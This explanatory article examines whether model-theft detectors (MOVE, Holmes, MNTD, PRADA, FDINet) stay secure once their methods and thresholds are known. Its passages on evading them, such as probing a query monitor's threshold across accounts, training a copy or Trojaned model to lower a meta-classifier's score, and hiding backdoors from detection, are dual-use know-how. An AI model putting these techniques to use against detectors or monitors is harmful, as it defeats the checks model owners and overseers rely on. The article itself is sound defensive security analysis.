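# Keeping model-theft detection confidential: do detection methods stay secure once their parameters and thresholds are known?

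## What a theft-detection pipeline contains and which parts can be secret

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of an AI model without its owner's permission. A thief can take the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or copy the model through its public interface. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method, in which the thief collects a set of inputs, has the target model label them, and trains a "substitute model" on the pairs. Engineers do much the same thing lawfully when they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger model. This is called distillation, and it becomes theft when the teacher's owner forbids it.

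Model owners use detectors with many settings to catch thieves, and most owners would rather keep those settings secret from them. Only some of this secrecy can be relied on, and cryptographers worked out most of the rules for judging which long before model theft was possible.

### Watching queries and testing suspects

An owner can get warning of theft while the copying is still going on by monitoring incoming queries for accounts whose traffic looks like data collection. If a suspicious model later turns up on someone else's server, the owner can query it to test whether it descends from the original, and use the result as evidence for a legal claim. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes both monitoring and this later verification as passive defences, because neither stops extraction by itself.

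Watermarking and monitoring both have weaknesses even when their settings stay secret. *Let Them Steal* (2026) points out that by the time an owner finds a watermark in a copy, the thief has already trained the copy. Monitoring can detect copying before then, but modern copying queries increasingly resemble normal use. The same paper found that even detectors that monitor whole sessions remained vulnerable when an attacker split the queries across many sessions.

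Verification works because a good copy inherits the original model's quirks as well as its skill. Oliynyk and colleagues separate accuracy (how often the copy gets the task right) from fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong). The owner can plant quirks on purpose, which makes them a watermark, or look for ones the model already has, which makes them a fingerprint. *Holmes* (2025) divides verification methods the same way. However, the thief can alter the copy before anyone tests it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists the alterations that watermark designers normally assume: pruning, distillation, fine-tuning, storing the weights at lower precision, and wrapping the model in extra instructions.

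Besides detection, providers can limit access or deliberately add noise to the outputs (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). These measures make copying harder, but they don't detect whether a user is attempting it.

### The parts of a pipeline

The method is the general procedure that a research paper describes. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a method called LLMPrint. LLMPrint picks random pairs of tokens (words or word fragments). For each pair, it searches for a prompt that makes the owner's model slightly prefer one token over the other at the start of its answer. A suspect model that shows the same preferences on the same prompts probably derives from the owner's model.

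The next part is the set of features the pipeline measures in the suspect's behaviour. LLMPrint measures which token the suspect prefers in each pair. A query monitor might measure how an account's inputs are distributed.

The pipeline then turns the features into a score. LLMPrint can do this by comparing preferences, but many pipelines use a meta-classifier, a small trained model that takes another model's behaviour as input. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes LLMmap, which sends eight fixed inputs to an application and passes the answers to a trained model that identifies the language model behind it. LLMmap is meant for identification in general, but a theft test uses the same components.

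Those eight inputs are probes, and so are LLMPrint's prompts. A key, by contrast, is a random secret that the owner can replace without changing the method. In a typical text watermark, the key determines which tokens are "green" at each point in the text. The model is made more likely to generate green tokens, and a detector with the same key counts them.

The last two parts are the threshold and the verdict. The threshold is the score at which the verdict switches from "not stolen" to "stolen". Researchers usually call all the adjustable parts of the pipeline the configuration. These are the classifier's architecture and weights, the features, the number of tests and the threshold.

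Few pipelines have every part. A query monitor has no probes, because the attacker supplies the inputs, and it often has no key. This leaves fewer parts to keep secret, and those are hard to hide well.

### What a verdict means

Suppose an owner has 20 LLMPrint-style prompts, and an unrelated model would match the owner's model on each with probability one half, like a coin toss. If a suspect model matches on 16, the p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would match on at least 16 by chance, which is about 0.006.

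Before the test, the owner sets the significance level, which is the largest risk of a false accusation they will accept. At a level of 0.01, the threshold in this example is 16 matches, because an innocent model reaches 15 about 2% of the time and 16 about 0.6% of the time. An innocent model that reaches the threshold is a false positive, and a stolen model that falls short of it is a false negative.

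A p-value of 0.006 means that an innocent model would produce a result at least this strong 0.6% of the time, not that the suspect has a 0.6% chance of being innocent. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies, and accuses every model with a p-value of 0.006 or less. If the owner catches all 10 copies, they will also accuse about 6 of the 990 innocent models, so more than a third of the accusations will be wrong.

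The coin-flip assumption is also a simplification, because unrelated models learn from overlapping data and may agree more often than chance. Hu and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by running the test on models known not to derive from the protected one.

Some thresholds are public. *JudgeStealer* (2026) applies a published watermark test that reports a watermark when the average z-score exceeds 4, where the z-score is the number of standard deviations above the score expected for unmarked text. The watermarked original scored 6.917. Two smaller models distilled from its outputs scored −0.219 and −0.256, so the test detected a watermark in neither. The watermark had barely carried over to these models, so they would have escaped detection even if the owner had kept the threshold secret.

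### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and obscurity

Most security engineers start from a rule that dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for army ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One is that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the rule, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and everything else should be treated as public knowledge. The rule is about how to design a system and does not require anyone to publish the design.

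Kerckhoffs had practical reasons for saying that a system should not need to be secret. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system, its tables, dictionaries and devices. He noted that this could be exposed even if no clerk was treacherous, because when many people hold a secret, any engagement that one of them takes part in can reveal it. A detector's method and configuration are similarly exposed, because they are spread across code repositories, contractors and former employees. Kerckhoffs also had reservations about keys. He wrote that the freedom to change them was essential, but that it was a deceptive advantage that no one should count on through a long campaign.

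In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon turned the rule into the mathematical assumption that the enemy knows the system. This short form, known as Shannon's maxim, is close to his wording. He conceded that a codebreaker often does not know the system. He still considered the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect others to find out their system. He also argued that an unknown method can be treated as part of the key, with a probability attached to each method the enemy thinks possible.

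That second reply lets one measure a secret configuration in the same units as a key. Suppose an owner secretly picks one of 8 classifier designs, one of 16 feature sets and one of 32 thresholds. An attacker who can list the options faces 4,096 combinations, equivalent to a 12-bit key. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. Real attackers will not have such a list, which makes their odds harder to calculate. Ed Felten, commenting on CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, wrote that one can calculate exactly the odds of guessing a random key, but that there is no hope of doing so for an algorithm. An owner who relies on a hidden design therefore cannot say how safe it is.

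Obscurity can still help. The CERIAS post, from a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that hiding details increases the work an attacker must do, and that the extra probing may reveal the attacker. It objects to secrecy as the primary protection because little defence remains once the secret is out. The *Guide to General Server Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, also says that security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation, but later advises administrators to hide version numbers and use non-standard file locations. NIST explains that these steps will not stop determined attackers, but will make them work harder and make them easier to notice.

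Secrecy is an extra layer on a sound detector if the detector would still catch most copies, at a tolerable false-positive rate, after its hidden part leaked. If it would catch almost none, its security depended on the secrecy.

Openness also lets users check a mechanism for themselves, a benefit that does not apply to a purely military cipher. Shostack + Friends (2005), a security blog, quotes the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on "open design". They argue that when protection rests on keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism safely, and a sceptical user can check that it is adequate. With a theft detector, the person accused on the basis of its results has the most reason to be sceptical.

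### Which parts qualify as secrets

Kerckhoffs's principle permits secrets, so the owner needs a way to decide what can be secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a test for defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err, and the same reasoning applies to theft detection. A defender should justify keeping something secret, and the secret should generally meet at least two conditions. It must be easy to replace, meaning that an efficient procedure can generate a new one after a leak. It must also be nonextractable, meaning that an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about it.

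Their example of a defence that fails adds one fixed random vector to every output of a model. The vector is easy to replace, but an attacker who knows what an output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting the correct output from the one returned. A defence that draws new randomness for each query passes, provided it holds up against an attacker who knows the distribution the randomness comes from.

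Applied to a theft-detection pipeline, the two conditions give roughly this:

| Part | Easy to replace? | Safe from extraction by queries? | Legitimate secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | No, a new one takes research | Often beside the point, since papers and staff reveal it | No |
| Features | Rarely, few measurements separate copies from innocent models | Doubtful, attackers can guess and test | No |
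| Meta-classifier | Only by retraining, and the new one may decide much as the old one did | Not if attackers see many verdicts | Doubtful |
| Probes | Yes if a program generates them, less so if experts write them | Until first use, when the suspect's operator sees them | Yes, for a limited number of uses |
| Key | Yes, by drawing a new random number | Yes if the design hides it, which the designer has to show | Yes |
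| Threshold | Cheap to change, but few values give acceptable errors | Not if attackers can see who gets caught | Weak |
| Verdict | Does not apply | No, the owner reveals it by acting on it | No |

An owner can replace a leaked key with any other random key, but changing the threshold changes the detector's error rates. In the coin example, moving the threshold from 16 to 15 more than triples the false positives, and moving it to 17 lets more copies through. After a leak, the owner has perhaps three or four sensible thresholds to choose from.

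A threshold can also leak without anyone stealing it. For example, a monitor might block any account that sends more than a fixed number of suspicious queries a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. A thief can send 500 from one account and see whether it is blocked. By halving the range with each new account, the thief can find the number with ten accounts. Delaying or randomising the blocks would slow this down, which is a reason to do so.

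A trained meta-classifier has the same problem in a worse form, because it is itself a model and the people it is meant to catch are practiced at copying models. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an established technique in which an attacker trains a substitute for a hidden classifier and designs inputs that fool the substitute. Those inputs often fool the original too. An attacker who sees enough verdicts, or who can train a substitute from the published method and some public models, may not need the secret weights to evade detection.

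Testing a suspect model can use up the owner's secret probes, because the owner has to send them to the model and its operator can log them. *Fingerprinting Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) acknowledges that running its verification reveals the secret test set, after which an adversary can retrain the model on those samples. The paper considers this acceptable when a trusted judge runs the check. *OML* (2024) describes a countermeasure that takes less work than retraining, a filter that refuses to answer any fingerprint query that has leaked. Its remedy is to put many fingerprints into the model so that losing one matters less.

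Keys are the part of the pipeline best suited to secrecy, but the design has to prevent them from being extracted. *iSeal* (2025) tries to prove that its fingerprint resists reconstruction from a limited number of observed inputs and outputs. The proof shows that, for a simplified, linear encoder, changing one bit of the input or the key changes about half of the encoded bits or more. This is a sign of a good cipher, but it does not guarantee that no one can recover the key.

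Another limitation is that replacing a leaked key protects only future releases if the key governs a mark that the owner trained into the model. Copies already stolen still carry the old mark. Methods such as LLMPrint, which find fingerprints in an unmodified model, have an advantage here because the owner can generate new probes to test copies that were already stolen.

### Four levels of attacker knowledge

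Whether a detector "survives disclosure" depends on what has been disclosed. Four levels cover most of the research:

- No knowledge: the attacker may suspect that a detector exists but knows nothing about how it works.
- Method known: the attacker has read the paper, but not the settings of this particular deployment.
- Configuration known: the attacker also has the features, the classifier and its weights, the number of tests and the threshold. Probes and keys are still secret.
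- Everything known: the attacker has the probes and keys as well.

Carlini and colleagues write that defeating a no-knowledge attacker is a bare minimum and does not show how a defence will do later. Similar tests still appear, as in *From Construction to Injection* (2025), where the thief knows that a model carries a fingerprint but not how the fingerprint was built, and so mostly falls back on general filters that reject oddly worded inputs. Watermark researchers more often assume that the attacker knows the configuration. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) gives its attacker the scheme and its public settings but not the key, and calls this standard in the field.

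The levels describe only what the attacker knows about the detector. Papers that assume the same level may still give the attacker different access to models. In *Pin It on Anyone*, for example, the attacker also has the unwatermarked base model and can read the probabilities behind each token.

The 20-prompt example shows how much the levels can differ. Suppose a stolen copy still matches on 18 prompts after some fine-tuning. A thief who knows nothing about the detection doesn't know what to change. One who knows the method can start disturbing the model's preferences between tokens, but can't tell when to stop. One who also knows the configuration can aim for at most 15 matches, but still can't see which prompts count, so the disturbance has to be general. Reversing roughly a fifth of all such preferences would only bring the expected score down to 15, and might well damage the model. A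 thief who knows everything, including the prompts, needs to change only three answers.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a detector to remain secure at the configuration-known level, but not when everything is known, just as no ordinary cipher survives the loss of its key. Once everything is known, security depends on how quickly the owner can recover. If the owner draws twenty new token pairs and searches for new prompts, the thief's three changes are probably useless.

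## MOVE and Holmes: classifiers that test whether a model was copied

The obvious reason to keep a meta-classifier secret is that a thief who has it can test the stolen model in private and keep altering the model until the verdict is "not stolen". *MOVE* and *Holmes*, two tests for image classifiers, both use a small meta-classifier. In *MOVE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the owner trains a faint mark into the model, then trains the meta-classifier to recognise models that have learned the mark. *Holmes* needs no mark. Researchers still build similar detectors. *LiteGuard* (2026) averages the scores of several small learned verifiers and reports theft if the average exceeds a threshold.

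### Dataset inference and its false accusations

MOVE was a response to an earlier test, *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021), which started from the observation that every stolen copy contains some trace of the owner's training data, however the thief made it. An image classifier tends to place images it trained on further from its decision boundaries (where its answer changes from one class to another) than images it has never seen. A copy inherits some of this pattern, and usually only the owner has the images needed to look for it.

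To measure the distance using only queries, the owner adds noise to an image in a random direction, step by step, until the suspect model's answer changes. A small regression network takes thirty such distances per image and scores whether the suspect model responds to the image as it would to private training data. A t-test then compares the scores of private and public images. Ten private images were enough to flag most kinds of copy with at least 95% confidence. A control model that was not a copy was not flagged, with a p-value of 0.675 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes.

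Li and colleagues found that dataset inference wrongly flagged some independently trained models as stolen. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained a model with a different architecture on each. Dataset inference flagged each model as stolen from the other, with p-values of about 10^-7 and 10^-5. When they added noise to one half before training, the p-value was still about 10^-4.

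*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains why the original control had passed. Maini and colleagues had trained the control model on the same public images they used to train the regression network, so the network had already learned what that model's behaviour looked like. When Szyller and colleagues trained an independent model on fresh images from the same source, the test flagged it as stolen, with a p-value of about 10^-8. Using more private images strengthened this false positive, and neither a larger regression network nor more training data removed it. This would matter in practice because two honest companies can easily buy similar data from the same vendor.

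The choice of control may also explain a discrepancy between the MOVE papers. *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design and reported that dataset inference did not flag the independent CIFAR-10 model as stolen, with a p-value of 1.00. The 2022 paper repeats the other dataset inference results from that experiment but gives a p-value of about 10^-31 for the independent model, without explaining the change.

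Dataset inference also missed real theft. Szyller and colleagues gave a thief the owner's whole training set and had the thief train on inputs crafted to cause errors (adversarial training). This evens out the distances that the test measures. On CIFAR-10, the p-value rose to 0.15 and accuracy fell by about six percentage points. The thief needed to know how the test worked, but not the weights of the owner's regression network.

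### How MOVE works

Li and colleagues concluded that the owner should look for something a model would not normally learn unless it was copied, and they chose artistic style. The owner picks a painting and uses a style-transfer program to redraw a tenth of the training images in that painting's style. A redrawn photograph of a horse keeps the label "horse", so the model still learns correct labels, but it also learns to recognize horses in oil paint, which a model trained only on photographs does not.

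The owner trains one model on the mixed data and another on the original photographs, and sells only the first. The second, a benign twin, shows how the model would behave without the mark.

MOVE then trains a meta-classifier to tell the marked model from its twin. If the owner can see the suspect's weights, the meta-classifier's input comes from the gradient for each restyled image, a list of numbers that measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on that image. MOVE keeps only the sign of each number. In the paper's experiments, this worked much better than using the full numbers, lowering the p-value for a distilled copy from 0.01 to about 10^-7.

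In the black-box version, the owner sees only the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each class. The classifier's input is the difference between the suspect model's probabilities for a restyled image and for the original photograph. One difference contains too little information, so the owner repeats the measurement with the restyled image flipped or shifted and joins the five results.

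Finally, the owner runs a paired t-test comparing the meta-classifier's outputs for the suspect and the twin on the same test images. If the suspect looks marked significantly more often than the twin, MOVE declares the suspect stolen.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The gap is the difference between the suspect's average score and the twin's. The white-box tests used 10 images, and the black-box tests used 100.

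| How the suspect was made | White-box gap | White-box p-value | Black-box gap | Black-box p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 0.97 | 10^-7 | 0.84 | 10^-74 |
| Distillation with the owner's training data | 0.53 | 10^-7 | 0.54 | 10^-24 |
| Training on labels obtained by queries | 0.52 | 10^-4 | 0.07 | 10^-3 |
| Independently | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

MOVE detected every copy and did not flag the independent model. It was weakest in the black-box test on a copy made from labels alone, where the thief saw only the original model's final answers, not their probabilities. This is also one of the likelier thefts, because almost any public interface gives the access it requires.

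### What the authors published and what an owner could hide

Li and colleagues published the method, the code, their usual settings and the style images. An owner who used MOVE on a commercial model would choose a new painting as the style image and could keep it secret, along with the restyled images and the weights of the twin and the meta-classifier.

The owner mainly needs to keep the painting secret. In the white-box test, a distilled copy produced the same gap of 0.53 on restyled images that the model had never trained on. The test therefore detects the style in general, and hiding which training images the owner restyled protects very little.

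The choice of painting also affects how well the test works. With two other style images, the black-box gap for the label-only copy was 0.81 and 0.74, compared with 0.07 for the first, although both did worse than the first on fine-tuned copies. An owner would probably gain more from trying several paintings before release than from keeping a mediocre one secret.

The black-box test also reveals the painting's style to whoever operates the suspect model. It sends the model each of 100 images once as a photograph and five times restyled, so 500 of the 600 queries share the same distinctive style. An operator who keeps logs could pick out the restyled images and train the copy on them.

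A thief can evade the test even more easily by returning only labels, and can learn this from the paper. The black-box version needs the suspect model's probabilities, and Li and colleagues write that theft cannot be identified accurately from labels alone. If the thief returns only labels, the owner needs the suspect model's weights, which Li and colleagues would obtain through an official arbitration institute.

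Neither MOVE nor Holmes argues that an owner should keep any of these things secret. MOVE's threat model states what the owner knows about the suspect and the theft, but not what the thief knows about the detector. By contrast, *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which tests for theft of image generators, says its framework depends on the thief having no access to the owner's private evidence set. *SPRINT* (2025), which traces generated images to their source model, assumes the attacker knows the whole scheme except for a secret key, and makes no security claim if the attacker learns the key.

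The argument missing for MOVE is roughly that a thief can be sure of evading the test only by computing its score, which requires the meta-classifier's weights and the style. The owner can hide both without affecting honest users, and can choose new ones for the next model. So the owner may as well publish the method and treat the weights and style as a secret key. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a thief without these secrets can't evade the test almost as well as one who has them, which should be tested by experiment.

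### The attacks that MOVE's authors tried

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on their own method, all against the white-box version. In the first, the thief fine-tuned the stolen copies on up to 20% of the owner's training images that had not been restyled, to try to make them forget the style. The p-values rose but stayed below 0.01.

The other three attacks use tools for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, switches on. Saliency maps show which part of an image drives the model's answer. On a backdoored model they highlight the square, but on MOVE's restyled images they highlighted the outline of the object. STRIP lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the answer stays the same, as it does when a trigger forces it. The randomness of the answers was 0.01 for the white square and 1.15 for MOVE's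 images, so STRIP would flag the square but miss the restyled images. Trigger synthesis looks for a pattern that would force the model to give one answer, but on MOVE it produced meaningless patterns.

These three results are much weaker evidence than they look. MOVE changes no labels and creates no trigger, so tools that search for triggers find nothing. The MOVE paper gives this as the probable reason why most backdoor defences are of little use for attacking it. A thief who mistakes the mark for a backdoor will fail, but anyone who has read the paper will know that it isn't one. None of the four attacks trains the copy to lower the meta-classifier's score.

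### Holmes

*Holmes* deals with models fine-tuned from a large pretrained one. MOVE fails on these. In the paper's test, even a direct copy of a fine-tuned model got a p-value of 0.55. The fine-tuned model had never properly learned the style and classified only 17.5% of the restyled images correctly, compared with 88.2% for a model trained from scratch.

Holmes therefore leaves the owner's model unchanged and looks for what that model learned specifically from the owner's data. It uses two extra models to separate this from what any model would learn from similar data, a distinction dataset inference failed to make.

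The first, the poisoned shadow, starts as a copy of the owner's model. The owner takes the 10% of training images that the model has learned best, stamps a trigger on them, gives them a wrong label and fine-tunes the copy on them. This weakens what the copy had learned about those images but leaves its general performance mostly intact. Subtracting the poisoned shadow's outputs from the original model's outputs leaves roughly what was specific to the owner's data.

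The second shadow model, the benign shadow, serves as an example of a related model that was not copied from the original. The owner fine-tunes it from the same pretrained model but leaves out the half of the data that the original learned best. The meta-classifier learns to tell apart how the original and the benign shadow each differ from the poisoned shadow. To test a suspect, the owner subtracts the poisoned shadow's outputs from the suspect's, gives the result to the meta-classifier, and runs a t-test over 100 images.

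On CIFAR-10, Holmes gave p-values of about 10^-14 for a direct copy, 10^-12 for distillation and 10^-4 for a copy trained on labels. It did not flag the independent model as a copy (p = 0.20), while dataset inference did, with a p-value of about 10^-9. Holmes needed both shadow models, because it also flagged the independent model when either one was removed.

An owner has less to keep secret with Holmes than with MOVE. The test images are the ones the model learned best, so a thief who has the training data and a copy of the model can work out most of them. The settings also have to stay within a narrow range. When the worst-learned images were poisoned instead, Holmes wrongly identified the independent model as a copy, with a p-value of about 10^-13. Holmes worked with four poisoning rates and, separately, with four rates of leaving data out. If all 16 combinations work, a secret choice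 among them hides four bits of information.

The Holmes paper assumes a more knowledgeable thief in its adaptive attacks than the MOVE paper does. The thief knows the method and has both the training data and the images used for testing. The first attack fine-tunes the copy on unrelated images, the second trains it on wrong labels for the test images to make it forget them, and the third prunes it by removing parts of the network.

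Holmes counts all 18 combinations of theft and attack as detected. In four of them, the published p-value is 0.01, exactly the threshold. The figures are rounded, so some of the four may be above it. In one of these cases, a copy distilled without real data and then trained on wrong labels, the gap had shrunk to 0.01 even though the thief had not used the meta-classifier.

### What a test against an informed thief would need

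The four levels of attacker knowledge each call for a different experiment. MOVE and Holmes cover only some of them.

| What the thief knows | What the experiment would need | MOVE | Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary changes to the copy, such as fine-tuning and pruning | Fine-tuning only | Yes |
| The method | A substitute detector built from the published code. The thief alters the copy until it passes the substitute, then the owner runs the real test | No | No |
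| The configuration | A copy trained to lower the real meta-classifier's score, on test images that the thief has to guess | No | No |
| Everything | The same training with the real test images, then a retest with new ones | No | In part: the thief has the images but does not use the meta-classifier |

At every level, the experiment should also report how much accuracy the thief gives up to evade the test, because a copy that no longer works does the owner little harm.

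The closest thing to the missing experiment concerns a related problem, detecting Trojans (backdoors) in models. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes MNTD, a meta-classifier that sends a set of inputs to a model and uses the answers to predict whether it contains a Trojan. The paper also tests MNTD against an attacker who knows everything about it, including its weights and the exact inputs. The attacker added MNTD's suspicion score to the quantity minimised in training, so the Trojaned model learned to keep that score low while learning its normal task and its hidden behaviour. It always evaded detection, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

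A thief with MOVE's or Holmes's meta-classifier could add the same term while fine-tuning a stolen copy. MOVE's white-box version would be somewhat harder to attack because it uses only the signs of the gradients. Taking the sign is not a smooth operation, as training requires, so the thief would have to substitute an approximation. The black-box version and Holmes have no comparable protection.

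The MNTD paper notes that a defender can prevent the attack by keeping the meta-classifier's weights secret. It then proposes a better defense, in which the defender gives the meta-classifier random weights, tunes only the inputs to suit them, and draws new weights for each detection task. An attacker who knows this can still draw their own random weights, train a model to evade the resulting detector, and hope that it also evades the real one.

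AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random Trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. Across nine tasks, the randomised detector's AUC was between 84% and nearly 100% against ordinary Trojans, and between 76% and 97% against the informed attacker. On one task it fell from 99.5% to 81.9%, and on another it barely changed. Hidden random weights were therefore far better than known weights, but the attack still partly carried over to them.

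### What a known threshold is worth

A thief who can compute the copy's score still needs the threshold to know when to stop altering the copy. MOVE's weakest result, the black-box test on a copy made from labels, shows how much knowing the threshold helps. The t-test divides the average gap by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual gaps divided by the square root of the number of images. With 100 images, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a t-value of about 3.17, and a p-value of 0.01 to about 2.36.

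If the spread stays the same, the t-value is proportional to the gap. To reach the threshold, the thief therefore has to reduce the gap from 0.07 to about 0.052 (0.07 × 2.36 / 3.17), a cut of about a quarter. A slightly larger cut brings the t-value below it. The distilled copy's p-value of about 10^-24 corresponds to a t-value near 13.6, so its gap would have to fall from 0.54 to about 0.09, a cut of more than four fifths.

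These figures are approximate because the paper rounds its p-values to powers of ten. A published 10^-3 could be anything from about 0.0003 to 0.003, so the necessary cut could be anywhere from 15% to 33%. Altering the copy may also change the spread.

Hiding the threshold would not help the owner much, because a thief would guess the customary values, 0.01 or 0.05. Secretly using 0.05 instead of 0.01 would force the thief to cut the gap by almost half instead of a quarter, but the owner would accuse innocent models five times as often. Keeping 0.01 and testing 400 images instead of 100 works better. This doubles the t-value, so the thief has to cut the gap by more than 60%, and the owner doesn't need to keep the change secret.

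Testing with more images can also strengthen a false accusation, as Szyller and colleagues showed. More images reduce random error, but if a model that wasn't copied has a small real gap for some other reason, they also make that gap more statistically significant.

### Holmes's theorem

*Holmes* includes a theorem about how good the meta-classifier has to be. Call R the share of test images on which it labels the suspect as stolen. Let β be an upper limit on how often it does this for an innocent model, and let τ be an extra safety margin chosen by the owner. With m images, the test reports theft if

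(R − β − τ) × √(m − 1) / √(R × (1 − R)) > t,

where t is the critical value for the chosen significance level. This is an ordinary t-test on a series of yes-or-no answers. The theorem solves the inequality for R.

With 100 images, a significance level of 0.01, and β and τ both set to 0.05, R must exceed about 0.19. The test still succeeds if the meta-classifier misses four images out of five, because an innocent model should trigger it on no more than one in twenty. The minimum R rises to about 0.57 with only 10 images and falls towards β + τ, here 0.10, as the number of images grows.

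The paper's definitions don't quite fit this reading. Under these definitions, one probability is the chance that the meta-classifier labels the suspect as stolen, and the other is the chance that it labels the same suspect as not stolen. The two must add up to 1, so keeping the second below 0.05 would force the first above 0.95 and make the theorem trivial. The theorem makes sense if the second probability refers to an innocent reference model, as it does in MOVE.

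Even on the sensible reading, the theorem accounts only for sampling error. It takes R as given, while an informed thief is trying to lower R. The thief can use the formula to calculate a target. In this example, the copy passes if the meta-classifier recognises it on 19 images or fewer. The theorem doesn't show how hard that is to achieve.

### The case for and against hiding the configuration

The best argument for hiding a meta-classifier is the MNTD experiment, in which an attacker always evaded detection with the weights but often failed without them. Theft tests also give a thief fewer verdicts to learn from than query monitors do, because the owner runs the meta-classifier in private, perhaps once per suspect.

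Replacing a leaked meta-classifier is also quick. For one of its tasks, MNTD needed about 14 hours to train the models that its meta-classifier learns from, but only 125 seconds to train the meta-classifier. Holmes trains its meta-classifier in about five minutes on one GPU. If the owner draws random weights for each test, as the improved MNTD does, the weights are close to a proper key. Neither MOVE nor Holmes draws random weights this way, so retraining might not change their verdicts much.

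The thief can also build a substitute. Based on the paper's timings for CIFAR-10, someone with the stolen model, the pretrained model behind it and the training data could reconstruct all of Holmes in about four hours on one GPU. A thief who copied the model through its interface would have to use similar public data, and would probably get a worse substitute. Before relying on secrecy, an owner would mainly need to know how much worse it would be, which neither paper measures.

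Secrecy also makes it harder for innocent people to defend themselves. Szyller and colleagues discovered dataset inference's false accusations by running its official code and changing only how they divided the data. If Maini and colleagues had kept the code and settings secret, an honest company accused with a p-value of 10^-8 would have had little evidence to offer in its defense. An owner can avoid most of this problem by publishing the method, the training code and the error rates on independent models, and hiding only the painting and the final weights. The accused could then build an equivalent detector and measure how often it flags models known not to be copies.

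## PRADA and FDINet: spotting copying queries when the threshold is known

A query monitor gives a thief many more verdicts to learn from than MOVE or Holmes does. The papers on two such monitors, PRADA and FDINet, assume that the thief knows the threshold and measure how much harder evading detection would make the theft.

### How PRADA works

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) studied thieves who have only a few real images and create the rest by altering them. They choose each alteration to reveal as much as possible about the target model, and usually change the image by a fixed amount, so many of their queries are the same distance apart. The distances between an honest client's images vary, roughly following a normal distribution (a bell curve).

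For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the outliers and runs the Shapiro-Wilk test, which produces a number W between 0 and 1. The closer W is to 1, the better the distances fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below the threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks without a false positive at a threshold of 0.96, two of them within 130 queries. On a model that reads traffic signs, it had no false positives at 0.87 but missed one attack out of four. At 0.94 it caught that attack too, but it also raised many false alarms about a simulated car that sent successive pictures of the same sign as it drove closer. The owner therefore has a narrow range of thresholds to choose from, and a thief who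 knows the method could guess the threshold fairly closely.

### Natural images defeat PRADA without any secrets

PRADA is weak against thieves who use existing images instead of creating their own. In an attack called Knockoff Nets, the thief sends ordinary photographs from another public collection and trains a model on the answers. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, tested PRADA against this attack on a CIFAR-10 model. After 500 queries, PRADA had caught more than 94% of the attackers who used altered images, but only 4.4% of those who used one collection of photographs and 1.6% of those who used another.

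On a similar model with 100 classes, PRADA detected none of the Knockoff attackers even after 1,000 queries. Its AUC against one version of the attack was 0.126, so a random honest client scored as more suspicious than a random attacker about 87% of the time. No threshold, secret or public, would make PRADA useful against that version.

Knockoff Nets also produced more accurate copies. When the CIFAR-10 model returned its probabilities, copies trained on photographs reached about 79% accuracy, compared with 41% to 43% for copies trained on altered images and 94% for the original model. The attack was not designed to evade PRADA, so a thief could have got past the monitor without knowing it existed.

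HODA, the alternative that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues proposed, uses copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which a thief normally lacks. The owner gives each query to all of the copies. A query is easy if the early copies already give the final answer, and hard if the answer settles only late in training. Most CIFAR-10 images from honest clients are easy, while copying queries are mostly medium or hard. HODA compares each client's mix of easy and hard queries with the normal mix. With 11 saved copies, it caught every attacker in the CIFAR-10 test after 100 queries, including those who sent photographs.

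### How FDINet works

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses the internal layers of the owner's model. For each class, FDINet keeps a set of anchors, which are training images that the model classifies with high confidence. When the model labels a new query "airplane", FDINet measures how far the query lies from each airplane anchor at five layers of the network. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances. A small classifier uses them to label the query as honest or copying.

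A single query is weak evidence of copying, so FDINet checks a batch of 50 or 500 queries from a client and raises an alarm if the share it flags exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold at the average share flagged in honest data plus three standard deviations. For batches of 50, this gave thresholds from 0.33 for faces to 0.77 for traffic signs. The rule is public, but a thief would need the classifier and similar data to compute the threshold.

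With batches of 50 queries, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of Knockoff batches on four image tasks. The paper reports that PRADA detected none at that batch size, but the comparison is unfair because PRADA does not start testing until it has more than 100 distances.

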